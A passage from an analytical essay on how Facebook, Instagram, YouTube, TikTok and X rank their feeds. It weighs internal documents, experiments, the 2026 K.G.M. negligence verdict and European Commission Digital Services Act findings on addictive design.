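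The angry face was also only part of the problem. With the September 2020 weights, and assuming that comments and reshares kept their old values, the parking quarrel in the example still scores 385 to the garden photo's 230 because of its comments.

### When better posts cost visits

Some of Facebook's internal tests measured whether improving the feed made people use Facebook less. The New York Times article *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) reports the clearest example. Facebook asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", then trained a model to predict their answers. When engineers used the model to push down posts that users would call bad, people saw fewer of them but also opened Facebook less often. The company calls these visits "sessions" and tracks them closely. The team then tried a weaker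 version, which left more of the objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce sessions, and Facebook launched that version.

This is good evidence that the company knew of a conflict between what users said about posts and how often they came back, and that it limited the improvement to protect the number of visits. It is weaker evidence that the extra visits were unwanted, because the company asked users about posts' effect on the world, and a post can be bad for the world and still interest the person who reads it.

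A second decision concerned reshares. Facebook's software boosted posts that it predicted would travel through long chains of people. Staff found that removing the boost for political and health posts reduced misinformation, and Facebook removed it for those posts in 2020. According to an internal note that the Journal obtained, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other subjects if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, a measure Facebook had introduced for the sake of users' well-being. In August 2021 Facebook said it would gradually give less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

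Other tests found no conflict between reducing harmful content and keeping users active. Facebook had spent three years arguing over this supposed trade-off. When it set the angry reaction's weight to zero, Merrill and Oremus report, users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not fall.

Tests can also show one result in the first weeks and the opposite result later. In *Notifications: why less is more* (2022), Meta's data scientists describe an experiment in which they sent some Facebook users only the notifications most likely to interest them. These people visited less at first, but their visits recovered over a longer period, and they ended up using Facebook more than people who got all their notifications. A plausible explanation is that people who receive mostly trivial alerts learn to ignore them all or turn them off.

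A two-week test would have led Meta to reject the change, which would have been worse for both users and the company. The early results of Facebook's two-year test of quality terms were also misleading about what was good for the company. The "bad for the world" result may have the same weakness, since sessions that fell in early tests might have recovered later, but nobody outside the company can check this.

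### Quick choices make a worse teacher

The feed also learns from behaviour that people give little thought to. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested how this affects racial and religious bias. Psychologists have found that people show more prejudice in snap decisions than in slow ones, often without wanting to. An algorithm that learns from snap decisions should therefore overestimate how much people prefer their own group. In a laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on more automatic choices were indeed more biased.

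Agan and colleagues then audited two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. News Feed learns mostly from quick responses to friends' posts. "People You May Know", which suggests new friends, learns from a decision people usually make more slowly. The researchers found that News Feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends outside the user's own group. For example, white Americans were less likely to see posts by their Black friends, and Muslims in India were less likely to see posts by their Hindu friends. The researchers detected no bias in the friend suggestions.

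The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the audit cannot prove that speed caused the difference, but the laboratory experiment makes that explanation more likely. The harm to users here is a worse service rather than lost time. They see less of people they deliberately accepted as friends because of how they scroll. This is an example of the error in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which a platform mistakes impulsive behaviour for what people want.

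### The 2020 election experiment

If the ranked feed favours angry posts, removing the ranking might make people less hostile to their political opponents. Academic researchers and Meta staff tested this during the 2020 American election and published the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). More than 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. For three months, a random half saw a reverse-chronological feed and the rest kept the normal one.

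The chronological feed also showed people more political posts on both platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Yet the researchers detected no significant change in political knowledge or in polarisation, whether measured by disagreement over issues or by dislike of the other party.

This is strong evidence against a large, quick effect of ranking on individual users' attitudes, but it does not settle whether years of ranked feeds made politics angrier. The participants had already used Facebook or Instagram for a long time, and three months may not undo that. Switching a few thousand Americans to another feed would also have given the Polish party no reason to return to positive posts. In a 2024 reply in *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues added that Facebook had introduced emergency measures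 against misinformation around the election, so the experiment's "normal" feed differed from the usual one for at least part of the experiment.

The drop in time spent is more relevant to whether the feed holds people, but it doesn't show whether they welcome the extra time. Facebook's researchers had asked users about that more directly.

### Users who say they cannot stop

*Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), by the Facebook researchers Cheng, Burke and Davis, combined a survey of 20,000 American users with records of their activity on the site. It counted use as problematic if people reported both a lack of control and serious effects on their sleep, work or relationships. About 3.1% of American users met this definition. In internal research that the Journal described in late 2021, about one in eight users reported compulsive use, so the estimate depends heavily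 on the wording and the threshold.

The 3.1% spent more time on Facebook than other users, particularly at night, and responded to notifications more often. They were also more likely to deactivate their accounts, which suggests that some were trying to cut down. They spent a smaller share of their time in the News Feed and a larger share looking at people's profiles, so the ranked feed is probably not the whole cause. They also rated Facebook as more valuable to them than other users did, though people can value something and still use it more than they want to.

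The researchers cannot say how much of this is due to Facebook. People going through a break-up or another upheaval were more likely to report a problem, and they might have turned to something else without Facebook. In 2026, a Los Angeles jury faced the same difficulty in the case of one young woman.

### The K.G.M. trial

K.G.M., a 20-year-old Californian whom her lawyers called Kaley, sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in 2023. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. She said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram as a child, at nine according to most accounts and at 11 according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, said she had spent up to 16 hours a day on Instagram, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026).

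She testified that she ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had, and that she found it hard to concentrate because she wanted to look at her feeds. She withdrew from friends and family. She said she developed depression and a distorted view of her body as she compared herself with others and used filters to change her face in photographs.

Her lawyers attacked the design of the apps because an American law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, protects companies from liability for what their users post. They blamed endless feeds, videos that play automatically, constant notifications and beauty filters, and compared the result to a "digital casino". The judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen.

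The internal documents shown to the jury dealt mainly with children. In one, Meta staff wrote that to win with teenagers the company "must bring them in as tweens". Another memo reported that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although the minimum age was 13. Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority. If people were not having a good experience, he asked, "why would they keep using the product?" Facebook's survey of problematic use is one answer to this argument from revealed preference, since it found people who kept using the product and said it was harming them.

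Meta's defence focused on K.G.M.'s life outside the apps. Its lawyers pointed to medical records indicating emotional and physical abuse at home, and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube's lawyers argued that YouTube is a video service like television, not a social network. They also said she had used it less as she got older and had watched Shorts for an average of about one minute a day since the format began. Both companies mentioned the safety features and controls they offer.

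On 25 March 2026, after 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent (Associated Press, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, 2026). Jurors decided that the companies knew, or should have known, that their services were dangerous to minors, that they had failed to give adequate warning, and that this was a substantial factor in the harm to K.G.M. They awarded her $3 million in compensation, and another $3 million in punitive damages because they decided that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. Meta bore 70% of the responsibility and YouTube 30%, so Meta's share of the $6 million was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million. Ten of the 12 jurors consistently agreed, one more than the nine required.

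### How far the verdict reaches

A jury that heard both sides, and saw documents most researchers never see, held the companies legally responsible for harm to one user. Its verdict weakens the defence that a company merely gives people what they want, because the jurors heard that explanation and rejected it.

The verdict does not establish how often Instagram or YouTube harms people. In an American civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, a much lower standard than scientists use. K.G.M.'s lawyers did not have to prove that social media was the only or even the main cause of her illness. A trial also has no control group, so nobody can observe how she would have fared with the same home life but without Instagram. Experiments that pay randomly chosen people to deactivate their accounts are a better guide to average effects, though they provide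 little evidence about a child who starts using social media at nine.

The jury judged a bundle of features, several of which, such as notifications and beauty filters, don't affect the order of posts, so the verdict didn't test the ranking formula either. In *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026), Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics says the evidence for any single feature will be weaker because it is the combination that affects children. She may be right, but that leaves a company or a regulator unsure which feature to change. The instruction to ignore content makes it even harder to tell, because an endless feed only holds people if it contains something to watch.

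The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June 2026, and both companies appealed in July. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) notes that their lawyers repeatedly objected at trial that the evidence strayed into protected content, which is likely to be an issue on appeal.

### The other cases against Meta

The day before the K.G.M. verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. News reports often mention the two verdicts together, but the New Mexico one is poor evidence about feeds that hold people for too long, because the case mainly concerned child safety. State investigators had posed as children on Facebook and Instagram and recorded the sexual solicitations they received, and the jury decided that Meta had broken consumer protection law by misleading the public about the risks.

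In August, in the second phase of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta was a public nuisance and ordered it to pay a further $567 million. He also limited users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, and required Meta to hide their like counts unless a parent decides otherwise. But he did not restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendations. He reasoned that competitors use the same features, so restricting only Meta's would harm the company. Meta said it would appeal.

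Later that month Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states*). The agreement ended a trial in Oakland, California, after about a week. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, had testified that the company looked at how often and for how long people used its products even when this harmed them, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had begun to defend its record. Under the settlement, Meta will put a "hard cap" on children's daily use and stop sending them notifications during school hours. The European Union is pursuing its own case over the design of Facebook and Instagram.

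A second Los Angeles trial was to test the claims of two more teenagers, who said they had begun using YouTube as early as age three. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with one of them days before jury selection and with the other on 30 October. Snap settled three days later, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026), and the trial ended before a jury had heard any evidence. In the cases next in line after K.G.M.'s, two young people had already settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district had settled with every company. Such settlements spare the plaintiffs a long trial but also keep internal documents out of open court.

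## TikTok: a feed ranked by predicted viewing, and the EU's case against it

TikTok's main feed, called "For You", shows one video at a time, and a swipe brings up the next. A new user can watch for hours without following anybody, whereas on Facebook people first chose their friends and the software then put the friends' posts in order.

This layout also gives TikTok unusually clear data. Only one video is on the screen at a time, so TikTok records how long a person watched it when they swipe to the next. Someone who watches sixty videos in half an hour supplies sixty measurements without pressing a button. When someone scrolls through a list of posts without touching any of them, the company has to guess which ones they looked at.

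The Wall Street Journal tested how much TikTok can learn from those measurements by setting up dozens of automated accounts. According to *How TikTok's Algorithm Figures You Out*, a short write-up of the test, TikTok needed only the time each account spent watching and rewatching videos to fill its feed with closely matched ones within an hour or two. The algorithm chooses 90 to 95% of what users see, according to the same write-up.

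### The formula

In December 2021 the New York Times columnist Ben Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, described an internal document that explained the algorithm to employees. It listed four goals: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". According to the technology newsletter Protocol, quoted in Carrigan's *The suprisingly familiar character of the TikTok algorithm* (2021), the same document said TikTok's "ultimate goal" was to gain daily users by bringing people back more often and keeping them longer on each visit.

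The document gave this formula for scoring a video:

score = (P_like × V_like) + (P_comment × V_comment) + (E_playtime × V_playtime) + (P_play × V_play)

The Times did not define the terms. *What Makes TikTok Tick* offers the most natural reading, in which P and E are predictions of how a given user will respond to a given video, and each V is the value TikTok places on that response. P would then be a probability, such as the chance of a like, and E an expected amount, such as seconds watched. According to Gizmodo, the document described the equation as "highly simplified".

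Suppose the feed can show a user either of two videos. Video A is a 15-second cooking tip, and video B is a one-minute clip that promises a surprise and holds it back until the end. The predictions and weights below are invented.

| Response | Weight | A: prediction | A: points | B: prediction | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 5 | 10% | 0.50 | 2% | 0.10 |
| Comment | 10 | 1% | 0.10 | 1% | 0.10 |
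| Seconds watched | 0.05 | 12 | 0.60 | 40 | 2.00 |
| Play | 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Total | | | 2.10 | | 3.00 |

B ranks higher because its predicted viewing time is longer, although the user is five times as likely to like A. If each second had a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.05, A would score 1.62 and B 1.40. The real weights are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth. The simplified formula also has no term for whether people were glad they had watched, which YouTube's surveys try to measure. The full system may include one, since "long-term user value" was among the goals.

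Julian McAuley, a computer scientist who reviewed the document for the Times, called the system "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" (quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data*, 2021). He attributed TikTok's advantage to huge amounts of data, highly engaged users and a setting where people are happy to let software choose for them.

### What TikTok's staff wrote about compulsive use

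In October 2024 a group of American states sued TikTok, alleging that the company had designed the app to addict young people. Kentucky's lawyers blacked out the parts of their complaint that drew on confidential documents, but Kentucky Public Radio recovered the text by copying and pasting it. A judge then sealed the whole complaint. The American broadcaster NPR reviewed the blacked-out passages in *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024). Most of these passages are the state's summaries of internal studies and messages, with some direct quotations.

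The best-known figure is 260 videos, after which Kentucky's investigators wrote that a user "is likely to become addicted to the platform". They added that this could take less than 35 minutes, a time they calculated themselves. Watching 260 videos takes just under 35 minutes if each lasts eight seconds, but 130 minutes if they average 30 seconds.

ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that TikTok's "habit moment" meant watching 260 videos *during the first week* of having an account. With 30-second videos, that is about 19 minutes a day. According to the complaint, the figure came from presentations about increasing user retention. So TikTok had probably found that new users who watched this much tended to stay, which doesn't show that they became addicted. People who enjoy the app from the start would watch more in their first week and also come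 back more, even if the first 260 videos had no effect on them. The figure does show that TikTok was looking for the point at which use becomes a habit and wanted more people to reach it.

Other passages bear more directly on unwanted use. TikTok's own research stated that "compulsive usage correlates with a slew of negative mental health effects", including poorer memory, less empathy and more anxiety. Staff also knew that compulsive use interfered with sleep, work, school and time with loved ones. Facebook's researchers used similar harms to define problematic use in 2019. But the TikTok passages that became public don't estimate how many people were affected, as Facebook's survey did. The correlation also doesn't show that compulsive use caused the mental health effects, since anxious people may turn to TikTok more.

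The documents are most damaging on TikTok's tools for limiting use. The company introduced a default prompt for teenagers who have spent 60 minutes on the app in a day. In an experiment, it reduced their average use from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107 (1.4%). Louisville Public Media (2024) reports that TikTok publicly called this prompt a limit, and that the first of its three "success metrics" was improving public trust through media coverage. None of the three was a reduction in teenagers' time on the app. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." An executive described the videos that urge people to take a break as a "good talking point" with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

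This is strong evidence about what the company wanted from its safety tools, but weaker evidence about what teenagers wanted. They had not set the 60-minute limit themselves, so ignoring the prompt did not break a promise to themselves. By the pause test that Kleinberg and colleagues proposed, most of TikTok's teenagers were still interested, unless the prompt was too easy to dismiss to interrupt an impulse. TikTok's staff had reason to suspect that teenagers were acting on impulse, because an internal document that Allyn and colleagues quote said that young adults can control their screen time but minors lack the "executive function" to do so.

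TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He pointed to default screen-time limits, tools for parents and the removal of users who appear to be under age. His objection about context is hard to judge, because the documents remain confidential and a plaintiff's lawyers chose the extracts. But in his reply he did not dispute the result of the time-limit experiment, and the screen-time limits he cited as a safeguard are the kind of tool that made almost no difference in that experiment.

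### What donated viewing records show

Researchers outside TikTok can study its users by asking them to download and donate their own records. Zannettou and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, collected records from 347 people, covering 9.2 million recommended videos. On average, people spent more time per day on TikTok the longer they had been using it. Their attention, measured by how much of the videos they watched, stayed at around 45%.

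Habit formation, in which use today raises use later, would explain this growth. The growth would also appear if TikTok got better at finding videos people enjoyed, although attention might then have risen too. The sample probably exaggerates the trend because it is unlikely to include people who tried TikTok and gave it up.

A second study, *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) by Vombatkere and colleagues, measured how much of the feed follows from a user's earlier behaviour. The researchers separated recommended videos that matched that behaviour from those that seemed to be experiments with something new, and compared the results with feeds shown to bots. Between 30% and 50% of the first thousand videos matched. This is compatible with the Journal's much higher figure, because the algorithm also chooses the experimental videos.

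Neither study asked people how long they had meant to watch, so both measure heavy and personalised use without showing that it was unwanted. Experiments that measure TikTok's value to users in money, including one in which students would pay for a world without it, are better suited to testing whether the use is unwanted.

### The Digital Services Act

In 2026 the European Commission issued three sets of findings on the design of these feeds. Its cases rest on two duties that the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) places on very large online platforms. Article 34 requires a platform to assess the risks its service creates, including those from its recommendation system. Article 35 requires it to reduce those risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. The Commission enforces these rules and can fine a company that breaks them up to 6% of its worldwide annual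 turnover.

The Commission therefore has to show that TikTok assessed the danger poorly or did too little about it, but not that any particular person used the app against their will. Even a final decision against a platform would be weaker evidence about users' wishes than the word "addictive" suggests.

#### February 2026: TikTok's addictive design

The first findings, on 6 February 2026, concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. About 170 million people in the EU use TikTok (Verfassungsblog, *Just One More Video…*, 2026). Officials believe that a constant supply of new videos feeds the urge to keep scrolling and puts the brain into "autopilot mode" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). This is roughly what Kleinberg and colleagues mean by moreishness.

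The Commission objected that TikTok's risk assessment had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Opening an app forty times a day shows only heavy use, which the user may be happy with. A child's use at two in the morning before school is more suspicious, though one would still have to ask whether the child had wanted to be asleep.

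The Commission also found that people could easily dismiss TikTok's time-management tools, and that parents needed time and skill to use the parental controls. The first finding is consistent with the 1.4% reduction in the Kentucky documents. The Commission wanted TikTok to change the service's basic design by disabling infinite scroll over time, adapting its recommendations and introducing effective breaks, including at night. TikTok said it would contest the findings (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

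#### July 2026: Facebook and Instagram

On 10 July the European Commission made similar preliminary findings about Meta, citing the same four features and the same two failures (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It found that Meta had disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimising formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. It also found that users could easily dismiss Meta's time-management tools, including those switched on by default for teenagers, and that links to mental health advice on a separate page did not seem to be enough either.

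The remedy for Meta differs slightly from the one for TikTok. The Commission wants Meta to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll *by default*, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". Users could presumably turn autoplay back on. Meta's own figures on hidden like counts suggest that most would not, so changing the default could alter use a great deal while leaving the choice to users. Restoring autoplay would also be evidence that a user wanted it.

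Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, puts the possible fine at up to $12 billion. Meta can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. At the K.G.M. trial, it defended itself partly by pointing to its safety features and controls, but the Commission argues that such tools do not work well enough. Meta may have better arguments on the law. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the finding's legal basis contestable and the announcement easier to understand as strategy and symbolism.

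#### November 2026: TikTok's "rabbit holes"

The third set of findings, on 6 November, extended the case from scrolling and notifications to the ranking itself. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more people interact with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. According to the full press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), TikTok's system treats repeated watching or liking of such videos as "positive signs of interest".

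The Commission is concerned about repetition, whereas the usual accusation against YouTube is that it leads viewers from ordinary videos to extreme ones. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" clips, which may be harmless individually but harmful when someone watches hundreds of them. The studies that found little evidence of YouTube radicalising its viewers therefore do not address the Commission's concern.

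In the Kentucky complaint, a TikTok employee who followed several accounts devoted to sad content recalled that it took 20 minutes to drop into a "negative" filter bubble. Dittmer (2026), a researcher at Amnesty International, supports the Commission's case in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*. Amnesty found that a child's account could go from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones in under an hour. Tests like these show what the software can do to an account that behaves in a certain way, but not how many real users behave like that. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that such patterns emerge from users and algorithms acting on each other, and that researchers are not close to being able to observe the whole process.

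TikTok's main countermeasure is "dispersion", which is meant to avoid runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. In its 2025 risk report, the company accepted that repeated viewing could harm well-being even when each video followed the rules, and it rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "medium". Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok supported this rating with figures on videos it had removed. Dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows, so removal figures cannot show whether it works.

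TikTok could produce better evidence. According to an internal review that Bloomberg obtained and Martin describes, the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure from a control group of about 10% of its users. Comparing that group with other users could show how far the changes reduced long runs of similar videos. But such a test leaves some users without that protection. According to the review, the control group included a 16-year-old boy who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

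The Commission concluded that dispersion is ineffective, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while. The finding about the button is the closest any of the three cases comes to showing use against people's wishes. A user who presses it has told TikTok what they do not want, and if similar videos return, the software is giving more weight to what they watch than to what they said. Mozilla found much the same weakness in YouTube's button, and it published its rates and described its method. The Commission has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, though officials say they analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and system design specialists. Until the Commission publishes more, outsiders cannot tell how quickly the button stops working, or for what share of users.

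The Commission therefore wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. In the example above, removing the points for seconds watched would put the cooking tip ahead of the drawn-out clip, 1.5 points to 1.0. There is some reason to expect users to benefit, since people in the experiment by Khambatta and colleagues felt better off with recommendations fitted to their ideals. But few people use the controls they already have, so TikTok would have to ask them more often or work with much less information.

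TikTok told the legal news service MLex that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works. It said it gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. TikTok could face the same maximum fine of 6% of turnover, but outsiders cannot calculate the amount because neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes its global revenue.

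### Where the cases stand

All three sets of findings are preliminary. They explain what the Commission suspects and why, but do not establish that a company broke the law. Before the Commission can adopt a non-compliance decision, which may carry a fine, the company can read the file and reply, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. A case can also end without such a decision if the company makes binding commitments that satisfy the Commission. TikTok made binding commitments in December 2025, but only on advertising transparency, a separate part of the investigation (law firm Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the DSA*).

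The November findings were the fifth set of preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA. According to the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, none had yet had far-reaching consequences for the company (*EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch*, 2026). In a post on 30 November, the European Commission (2026) still described its latest finding of a breach as preliminary. There is no sign of a final decision against Meta over addictive design either, and a separate inquiry into rabbit holes on Facebook and Instagram was still open in July.

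In the United States, TikTok settled with Alabama in September 2026, just before a trial there, and agreed to introduce safety features for teenagers in the state. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calculates that Alabama receives $116.2 million at once and a further $183.8 million if enough other states also settle. Commission officials told reporters that the settlement addresses the recommendation system in less depth than their own case does. In September the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

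## Twitter and X: does the feed show what users say they want?

The European Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for. X (Twitter until July 2023) is well suited to testing how much difference that would make, because its users could choose between two feeds. The default, "For You", was ranked, while "Following" showed posts from the accounts a user had chosen, newest first. A browser extension could collect both at once, so researchers could compare them without the company's help.

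### Twenty tweets, rated one by one

The most direct comparison is *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023; journal version 2025). In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, hiding the page until it finished so that nobody read them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed.

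The researchers left out advertisements, shuffled the two sets of tweets together and asked participants about each tweet in turn. Participants said what the tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel and whether it was political. If it was, they also said whether it expressed hostility to one political side. Finally, they answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. That answer was the measure of stated preference.

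The table gives the main differences between the ranked and chronological tweets, in standard deviations (SD). A plus sign means the ranked tweets scored higher.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
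| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The algorithm increased anger the most. About 62% of the political tweets in the ranked set expressed it, compared with 52% in the chronological set. Readers also felt a little sadder, more anxious and happier after reading the ranked tweets, which suggests that the algorithm promotes tweets that evoke strong feelings in general, as well as anger.

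The differences in stated preference are much smaller. If ratings followed a bell curve, people would prefer a randomly chosen ranked tweet to a randomly chosen chronological one about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, the figure would be about 45. These conversions are rough because people could choose from only three answers.

### What the ratings support

Overall, participants in the audit wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones. The algorithm's picks were rated lower only on politics, where they were compared with political tweets from accounts that participants had chosen to follow. The lower rating doesn't mean that participants disliked the algorithm's picks. The audit therefore supports a narrower claim than the common criticism that the algorithm shows people what they do not want.

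The ranked feed pleased people only slightly more overall, which is still striking because Twitter's own tests showed that they read far more posts on it.

Moreishness, the pull from one item to the next in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, would produce this pattern. But people might also keep scrolling willingly because the feed gives them a slightly better chance of finding something good. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations, because it covered only the first ten tweets of each feed and did not measure when people wanted to stop.

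The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% versus 43%), so the results may not hold in the same proportions for everyone.

### Ranking by the ratings

Milli and colleagues then used the ratings to build a third feed. From the twenty or so tweets each person had rated, they took the ten that the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranked feed, this selection was happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

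The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It was less hostile mainly because people had rejected attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers also found no significant difference in how readers felt about either side after reading the new feed rather than Twitter's.

People favoured their own political side even when a survey asked them to stop and think, whereas Agan and colleagues' Facebook audit linked favouritism towards one's own group to quick reactions. The survey result complicates the hope that people would be more open-minded if platforms followed their considered choices.

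This drawback may be avoidable. In a variant of the new feed, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility to a political side. This greatly reduced hostile tweets without giving people more from their own side. Many tweets tie because there are only three possible answers, so tie-breaking can serve a second goal like this one.

Both versions drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. People might welcome civil tweets from opponents if the pool contained more of them. Nobody used either version in daily life, so the experiment also can't show whether people would have spent less time on it.

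### Can people's answers be trusted?

Survey answers can be unreliable because someone rating a twentieth tweet may be bored, and people tend to rate things generously. Shuffling the two sets of tweets together helps with both problems, because a bored or generous person then treats the sets alike. Boredom and generosity still make a real difference harder to detect, but they are unlikely to create a false one. Milli and colleagues also excluded people who failed attention checks.

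Readers might also see anger where there is none, especially in opponents' tweets. The researchers therefore had GPT-4, a language model, label the emotions and hostility in the same tweets, and its labels led to the same conclusions. They could not check stated preferences this way, because no outside judge can say whether a person wanted to see a tweet.

It is harder to rule out that participants gave the answers that sounded right. They may have marked down the ranked political tweets for being angrier, even if they read such tweets eagerly. But people who were just being polite should object to abuse of either side, and the participants mostly objected to abuse of their own. Their answers look more like real preferences, including unflattering ones, than attempts to make a good impression.

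### Values, likes and replies

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied people's general values instead of asking about single posts. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American X users and recorded how important each person considered 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. The list comes from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which researchers have tested in many cultures.

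An extension collected each person's two feeds, and a language model labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in "For You". They used a rank correlation to measure how well this pattern matched people's own priorities. The correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

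| Compared with the person's own values | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | +0.30 |
| Values the algorithm promoted, all users | −0.15 |
| Values the algorithm promoted, Democrats | −0.23 |
| Values the algorithm promoted, Republicans | −0.04 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but the algorithm tends to promote posts from those accounts that fit their values less well. Posts expressing conformity, security and tradition became more prominent, while posts expressing care for others became less so. A repeat of the study again found a clear mismatch for Democrats (−0.20), but a very slight match for Republicans (+0.04). Participants in both parties thought the algorithm suited their values better than it did, which may be one reason few people try to correct it.

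Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are to blame. The posts people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to hardly matched, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07). People often reply to argue, and code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Arguing with a post could therefore lead the algorithm to show the user more posts like it, which could prompt more arguing.

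The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of engagement was replies, which suggests about 65 replies. They say the explanation still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news item from the institute that helped fund the work, overstates the finding when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. Most engagement was likes and reposts, which went largely to posts that people agreed with.

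Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave better support for the loop in a response included in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier wrote that predicted replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger), and that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of it. According to Bier, X had fixed this a month earlier by giving predicted replies 15 times more weight on posts by friends. Bier said the change cut ragebait by a factor of about ten, but gave no data for that. The admission about the cause is easier to believe because it reflects badly on the company.

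A mismatch in values is also weaker evidence of unwanted content than Milli and colleagues' ratings. Someone who values caring most may open X to follow a war or an election and want to see posts about security.

### Feeds built from stated wishes

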